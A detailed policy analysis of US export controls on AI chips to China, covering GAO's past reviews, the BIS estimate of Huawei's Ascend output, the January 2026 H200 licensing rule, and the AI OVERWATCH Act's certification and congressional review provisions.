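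Whatever the aim was, the agencies had done little to find out whether the controls worked:

- Commerce had not studied the foreign availability of chip-making equipment since 1987.
- Neither Commerce nor Defense had assessed the cumulative effect of chip technology sales to China.
- Commerce had not studied how the controls affected American equipment makers.
- US officials in China had not checked how buyers used any of the licensed equipment in the previous five years.

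The Defense Department disputed that China had advanced so far. It cited a 2001 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, but that study used industry data from 1997, while GAO had collected its own data from Chinese factories in 2001. By GAO's figures, the smallest features in Chinese chips shrank from 0.8 to 0.18 microns over roughly those four years.

GAO recommended that the agencies carry out the missing assessments. In May 2006 Commerce replied that it had not started any, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. In *Export Controls* (2008), however, GAO accepted that Commerce had met the recommendation's intent by using other information on foreign suppliers and setting up an office to study them. Defense had dropped its own requirement for a yearly study of cumulative effects.

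The 2008 report also shows that a country's best factory is a poor guide to its overall output. China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, was still only one generation behind American companies. But an industry association estimated that only about 7 per cent of the chips made in China were that advanced, and that 82 per cent of the country's capacity was four to seven generations behind.

### Huawei's 2023 phone

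In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. On 19 September, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that the US government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale" (Toh, in *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*).

The chip itself should not have been a surprise. Van Gerven pointed out in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* that older lithography machines can make such chips, and that Chinese companies had only recently lost access to the equipment. Raimondo was right to treat volume as a separate question, but she did not say how many chips would count as "at scale". The Washington Examiner, in *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023), took her to mean enough to keep up with the United States.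 By that standard, China still cannot make them at scale in 2026. If a few million dies a year counts as "at scale", her reassurance was out of date within about two years, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025.

### The estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to the news report *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) shortened his capacity forecast to "just 200,000".

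Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips that year, four times the capacity Kessler had given. Patel and colleagues, who forecast 805,000, called his figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Either Kessler's figure was too low or he was counting something else. The table lists some possibilities.

| What is counted, for 2025 | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Kessler's "production capacity" | 200,000 or fewer |
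| Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Very few |
| Ascend 910Cs shipped | 653,000 |
| All Ascend chips | 800,000 to 805,000 |
| Chips for which SMIC could make the logic dies | Nearly 1.5 million |

Production stayed under Kessler's ceiling only if we count just the chips with Chinese memory. If BIS meant that, it was right, though its ceiling was much higher than necessary. But Kessler was also describing deliveries to Chinese companies, which could use chips with Samsung memory just as well, so the natural reading is that he meant all Ascend chips. In that case, his figure was about a quarter of the likely total. The exact size of the error is uncertain because the two outside estimates are not independent of each other.

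Huawei's stockpiles of foreign memory and TSMC dies are the most likely explanation. An analyst who counted only what Chinese factories could make in 2025 would have missed them. The stockpiles were at least partly visible to BIS. It had blacklisted Sophgo, the alleged intermediary for the dies, five months before the hearing, and its own controls had prompted the rush to buy memory.

Kessler did warn Congress against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly. The warning was sensible, but lawmakers who trusted the number would still have thought Huawei had far fewer chips than it did.

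Six months later, White House officials reportedly assessed Huawei's capabilities much more favorably when they approved H200 sales. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted a press report that the officials had judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Estimates of Huawei's production capacity also reportedly influenced the decision to approve the sales.

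The comparison between the two systems is reasonable for individual systems. Huawei's, with 384 Ascend 910Cs, has the arithmetic power of about 290 H100s, while Nvidia's, with 72 Blackwell chips, has that of about 180. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips per system and makes far fewer chips. Its 800,000 chips from 2025 would have been enough for about 2,100 of its systems, while the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold that year would have been enough for 62,500 Nvidia systems.

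Kessler's low figure suited an agency whose controls were being questioned, and the higher assessment of Huawei suited officials who wanted to allow sales. This gives Congress good reason to ask for the calculations behind such figures, though it does not show that either group slanted its assessment.

### Forecasts that overstated China's progress

Other forecasts were too high. GAO's April 2002 report included a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that China's market for chip-making equipment would grow to $7 billion by 2003. GAO's 2008 update put purchases in 2006 at about $1.6 billion from foreign suppliers and $56 million from Chinese ones. The estimate and the purchase figures may not cover exactly the same equipment, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. The 2002 report also described plans for 10 to 20 new advanced factories by 2005, at more than $1 billion each.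 The low spending suggests that many of these factories did not open on time.

GAO also overestimated Chinese equipment makers. In 2008 it wrote that they might "soon" supply machines for making nearly state-of-the-art chips, though it noted that China had no domestic source of lithography machines. Eighteen years later, no Chinese lithography machine is known to be printing AI chips in volume.

A correct statement about capacity can also lead to an overestimate. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they expected Huawei "to be able to make millions of chips this year", but further on they forecast shipments of only 805,000 because memory was in short supply. A policymaker who read only the first statement would have expected at least twice as many chips as they forecast.

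Their forecast for 2026, by contrast, now looks too low, because they did not expect Huawei to switch to slower memory. Analysts who assume a company will keep making the same product can miss how it adapts to a shortage.

### How to make the next assessment more reliable

Officials should define terms such as "at scale" and "widely available" with numbers before using them. For chip production, they should give separate figures for dies made, chips finished and chips shipped, and show how many of the finished chips depend on foreign dies or memory. If they had done this, Kessler's figure would have been easy to interpret, and Congress could have seen whether BIS had counted the stockpiles.

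The June 2025 BIS estimate of "at or below 200,000" set a ceiling but gave no lower limit and no stated chance of being wrong. A range is more useful with an explanation of which assumption affects it most. In this case that was probably how much foreign memory Huawei still had, and BIS could have given one estimate that included the stockpile and another that left it out. Even very wide ranges are worth publishing, because officials can then see that a decision should not depend on the middle figure.

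Companies often know their markets better than the government does, but they also have a stake in the policy, so officials should use their information but verify it. GAO disproved the claim about Itanium servers largely by contacting the ten companies that officials had named. Commerce could have done the same before the president raised the limit. For AI chips, officials could compare what Nvidia says about Huawei's output with customs data, teardowns and Huawei's orders for memory.

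**Dissenting views.** In 2002 the State Department argued that controls on supercomputers no longer worked because countries could link weaker ones together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked computers did not match a single powerful machine. The president's report did not include State's argument, and Congress learned of the disagreement from GAO. The AI chip strategy should let each agency record its own estimate when it disagrees with Commerce's. Estimates from the intelligence agencies would be especially useful, since they neither issue licences nor promote exports.

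Under section 1211, the president had to report only when he wanted to raise the limit, so officials wrote each report to justify a decision he had already made. The June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar weakness, because it requires an updated strategy only before a change in the thresholds. A yearly update would separate the assessment from the decision, but a legal deadline doesn't ensure that agencies do the work. A defence act for fiscal 2000 required yearly updates through 2004 on what supercomputer exports to China meant for national security, and GAO found in 2002 that the Defense Department had not completed the required studies. Congress could make agencies more likely to comply by suspending new licences whenever an update is late.

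Each update should also show the previous year's forecast next to the best estimate of what happened, and explain any large gap. If BIS had done this for 2025, it would have had to explain why its figure of 200,000 chips differed from outside estimates of 800,000, or correct the figure before anyone used it again.

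## From assessment to licence

A strategy would describe whole countries, but licensing officials decide about one shipment at a time. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) January 2026 rule, the exporter vouches for each sale of H200s to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, in the June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee, would require BIS to vouch to Congress for each sale. Both focus on who will use the chips, which American officials can hardly check. The only limit on total sales is a cap in the January rule, which depends on how many chips Americans have bought, not on what China would gain.

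### The terms of the January 2026 rule

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, as does AMD's MI325X. According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have already been on sale in the United States in January 2026.

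The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Its exports of the chip to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, so a chip made only for China would have a cap of zero. The cap applies to each product, not to each buyer, and counts everything since the chip's American launch. BIS states the cap in numbers of chips in its introduction and in TPP in the regulation itself, but the two are equivalent for a single model.

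An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, so the test cannot reveal anything about the buyer. Testing also brings the chips into the United States, where, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains, they would presumably incur the 25 per cent tariff.

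Under the remaining conditions, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must also describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list anyone from China, Russia, Iran or five other places who will rent remote access to the chips.

A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to transfer the weights of any model trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a Qwen model it trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download them. BIS would struggle to enforce the condition, because outsiders usually cannot tell which chips a company used to train a model.

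BIS's later measures, the May reminder about foreign subsidiaries and the November rule on remote access, concern Chinese companies' access to chips outside China.

### What the House text would add

Before approving a licence for a covered chip, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed licence and four certifications:

- The buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and BIS has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure this.
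- The sale will not harm the US defence industrial base, including American customers' supply of chips and high-bandwidth memory.
- The sale will not harm the US lead in installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

BIS would have to attach the analysis behind each certification. It would also have to assess how the sale affects American leadership in AI, including the US share of the world market for models, cloud services and chips. These shares can move in opposite directions. Feith told the Senate that selling more chips to China could weaken America's overall position by helping Chinese companies build better models and cloud services.

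The Director of National Intelligence could add an alternative assessment "if applicable", a phrase the text does not explain. The clause covers only the assessment of American leadership in AI. The intelligence agencies probably know more than BIS about a buyer's military ties, but the text gives them no separate say on the certification about those ties.

### An application for 100,000 H200s

Suppose Nvidia applies to send 100,000 H200s to a large Chinese cloud company for a data centre in mainland China. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $2.5 billion to $3 billion, with a tariff of $625 million to $750 million. The order would contain twice as many chips as the 50,000-chip training run used for comparison earlier. Real licences have been only slightly smaller. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS let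 Nvidia sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

Under the January rule, officials would start with the chip's specifications, which they can check using only the datasheet and the laboratory's results. The effect on American supply is harder to judge. If Nvidia sold H200s that it already had in stock, it could truthfully certify that no American customer would wait longer. That might not be true of newly made H200s, because the wafers could be used for Blackwells instead. About 63 dies of the H200's size fit on a wafer, so 100,000 H200s need about 1,600 wafers even if every die works. A Blackwell chip has two dies of roughly the same size, so the same wafers could supply about 50,000 Blackwells. If each Blackwell has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, together they would have 25 per cent more than the H200s.

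If American customers were waiting for Blackwells, and TSMC could use the same capacity to make Blackwells or the exported chip, Nvidia could not truthfully certify that the sale did not reduce their supply. Only Nvidia and TSMC know how much spare capacity there is. None of the strategy's six topics covers American waiting times, so BIS would have to ask the companies.

The cap would probably not stop the sale. If Americans had bought 1.8 million H200s, Nvidia could export 900,000 to China, and this order would use a ninth of that.

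Nvidia would then pass on the buyer's assurances about its own customers. The strategy's findings on military use would help officials decide how much to worry, but they would describe the Chinese military (the PLA) as a whole. Procurement records can show that the PLA rents computing power from Chinese companies, but not whether it will rent from this buyer next year.

Finally, BIS would weigh the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The rule sets no formula for this decision. According to its introduction, the conditions are partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A sale of 100,000 H200s would not put China ahead, since Nvidia produces that much computing power in less than two days. BIS would therefore probably approve the application, as it did the real ones.

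Under the House text, BIS would have to make the four certifications for the same order.

| BIS certifies that the sale or buyer will not | Strategy findings that would help | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Support military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities | How covered chips affect each of these | The buyer's future customers, and who will use the models it trains |
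| Harm the defence industrial base or American supply | Almost none | Spare capacity at Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers |
| Harm the US lead in installed computing power | Chinese and allied chip production; Chinese access to foreign chips | How large a loss counts as harm |
| Harm national security | All of them, including whether sales slow Chinese production | Whether one sale of this size affects Chinese production at all |

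Officials could work out the effect on the US lead mostly by arithmetic. By the earlier estimates, the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (72 per cent of 20 million) and China had 1.8 million, a ratio of 8 to 1. The sale would reduce the ratio to 7.6 to 1 (14.4 ÷ 1.9). BIS could never approve a sale of covered chips to China if any reduction counts as harm, but it could approve millions of chips if the United States only has to stay ahead. The text does not specify a number, so an administration could choose the reading that suited its policy.

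### The same order in Blackwell chips

BIS would not need to go through these steps for a Blackwell chip. The House text classes the chip as restricted and requires BIS to refuse a licence. Under the January rule, a Blackwell faces a presumption of denial, which officials can still override.

Both sets of thresholds apply to individual chips, not to shipments. About 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s match the arithmetic power of 100,000 H200s. BIS would have to refuse an order for even one B200, but it could approve all 100,000 H200s. Newer chips do the same work with fewer machines and less electricity, but a buyer with enough H200s can still train a frontier model.

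The House text has no emergency waiver for restricted chips, although presidents can waive congressional review of arms sales in an emergency. Khawam finds the omission defensible because he can think of no plausible emergency that would require selling advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran. But he sees a strong argument for having Congress review these sales too, since a statutory ban can outlast the reasons for it. Supporters of a ban reply that review is too permissive because Congress would usually have to override a veto to stop a sale, and the record on arms sales supports them. A ban that expires after 18 months, like the one in press accounts of the December bill, would also reduce Khawam's concern about a ban lasting too long.

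### Certifying that a buyer "will not" help the military

BIS would have to certify that the US government has no information indicating that the buyer has supported, supports or will support the capabilities in question, "directly or indirectly". The government has already published such information about the largest buyers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

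BIS approved chips for all four buyers. The January rule does not mention the Pentagon's list and uses its own definitions of a military user. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr. The House text would require BIS to explain why a Pentagon listing did not count as information against the buyer.

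The buyer's future conduct is even harder to assess. If a country has a military-civil fusion policy, or a law that makes companies help its security services, BIS would have to explain how the licence conditions deal with it. A condition in an American licence does not exempt a Chinese company from Chinese law. BIS could threaten to end future shipments if the buyer breaks a condition, but it would first have to discover the breach, and location checks do not detect whether the buyer is renting out the chips.

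The wording also sets no minimum amount of support. Existing law is more flexible because an official can weigh whether a contribution is significant. In Office of Rep. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, the two Democrats quote that law's stated policy of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. Under the new wording, a company that publishes a model has arguably supported the military indirectly if a PLA unit downloads it. On a strict reading, the certification would amount to a ban because no large Chinese AI company could pass, while a loose reading would let BIS sign it for almost anyone.

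The requirement to have "no information" also creates a bad incentive, because BIS could certify a poorly investigated buyer more easily than one that the intelligence agencies had studied closely. Congress could remove this incentive by requiring the agencies to search for military ties and describe what they looked for.

Critics think no conditions would work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security concluded that the January certifications face "significant verification challenges". Khawam, who cites them, adds that buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the military. Chris McGuire argues that no policy that permits sales can be practical and enforceable while protecting national security. He would ban all AI chip exports to China.

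The administration replies that the terms are strict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's announcement of the rule that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In these statements, neither official explained how BIS would detect a breach inside China, so Egan and Sanders have the stronger argument.

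Jensen Huang bases his defence of sales on his argument about Huawei. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should not sell powerful chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have a commercial stake, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Huang's argument could support the certification on national security if the evidence on Chinese production confirmed it, but it could not support a certification that the buyer will never help the military.

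McGuire is probably right that BIS cannot enforce the conditions, but the stronger reason to refuse a licence is that the buyer itself could use 100,000 chips to train a better model, for example, which the PLA could then use. BIS can control how many chips it licenses even if it cannot see who uses each one.

### Many licences and no total

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

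| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These come to 572,000 chips, so the committee's total of 879,868 includes about 308,000 more. ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for 150,000 chips, half of them from AMD through a subsidiary, so an official who looked at only one application would have seen 75,000.

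If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, a licence for 75,000 chips would enlarge the stock in China by about 4 per cent, and all the approved chips together would enlarge it by almost half. One licence would reduce the US lead from 8:1 to about 7.7:1, while all of them would reduce it to 5.4:1. The House text requires a separate certification for each licence, so BIS could truthfully report a small effect every time. The January rule does cap combined sales to all buyers, but it sets a separate cap for each product. Buyers can therefore turn to AMD once sales of Nvidia's H200 reach their cap.

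Kessler answers that few chips have moved, and he seems to be right. The records mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped", and only about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached the mainland by November. But Beijing could let in more while the licences remained valid. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that even small sales will help the Chinese military by making up for the lower quality of domestic chips. Smuggled chips would do the same, however, for military projects that need only a few.

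A yearly ceiling on all American AI chips sold to China would limit the total directly. BIS could express it in H100-equivalents and report how much of it each licence used. The strategy would be the natural place to set the ceiling. If it were set at 10 per cent of China's stock, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, BIS could approve two of the 75,000-chip licences but not a third.

### When the licence contradicts the strategy

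The House text does not require the certifications to agree with the strategy, though the Commerce Department would be responsible for both. If the strategy concluded that H200s would help Chinese cyber units, BIS could still certify the next sale as harmless. The committees could at least use the attached analysis to check BIS's assumptions and see, for instance, whether it put Huawei's output at 200,000 chips in one document and 800,000 in another.

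The strategy would also go out of date. Without a yearly update, BIS could approve a licence in 2029 using figures from 2027.

Disagreements between departments already matter. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that two of The Information's sources also described him telling staff, in some cases, to approve exports over other departments' objections. The sources are anonymous, but the House text would not fix the problem they describe. It would require BIS to act "in coordination with" the other agencies, but not to get their consent. If BIS had to attach each department's recommendation, Congress would at least know when the Pentagon had objected.

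### Thirty days for Congress

Congress could stop the licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days of receiving the certifications, or within 60 days if BIS sent them between 10 July and 7 September. The resolution could name only the chips, their number and the buyer, so Congress could not use it to rewrite the licence conditions or change export policy generally.

A president can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto a resolution, so both houses would have to pass it within about two weeks to leave reasonable time for an override. Many members would have to vote against a president of their own party within a month of first seeing the application.

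The drafters borrowed this procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed congressional review of major weapons sales since 1976. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under that act and that none has blocked a sale. David Sacks endorsed a social media post saying that the chip bill "handicaps" the president's ability to position the United States against China (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). If he meant the review procedure, the arms-sales record suggests that Congress is unlikely to use it to block chip exports.

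Congress has had more influence over arms sales before the formal period begins. The State Department confidentially tells the committees about a planned sale, typically 20 to 40 days earlier. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and raise concerns about the buyer. The department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" a sale if a committee's chair or senior minority member places a hold on it. The two sides then negotiate, and the department can change the terms or quietly drop the sale without a vote in Congress.

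The department has no legal duty to respect a hold, but it usually does because a public fight could damage relations with the buyer's government and Congress might respond by tightening the law. A hold fails when an administration is willing to accept those risks. In February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed a hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Opponents could then only propose a joint resolution.

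BIS could brief the committees informally on chip licences in the same way, and the House text would not prevent it. An administration in trade talks with Beijing might prefer a private objection to a public one. Khawam doubts that this practice would develop, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes it. It is even less likely because Mast, who could place a hold, opposes H200 sales altogether, so BIS could not satisfy him by changing a licence's terms.

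Congress would still get information earlier through the formal notice. Mast published the 2026 approvals six months after the last of them, whereas under the House text the committees would receive each application at least 30 days before BIS issued the licence. Their staff might have trouble keeping up. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year under the January rule. If it wanted to approve half of them, the committees would have to review about four a month, each with its own analysis of the buyer, American supply and the US lead.
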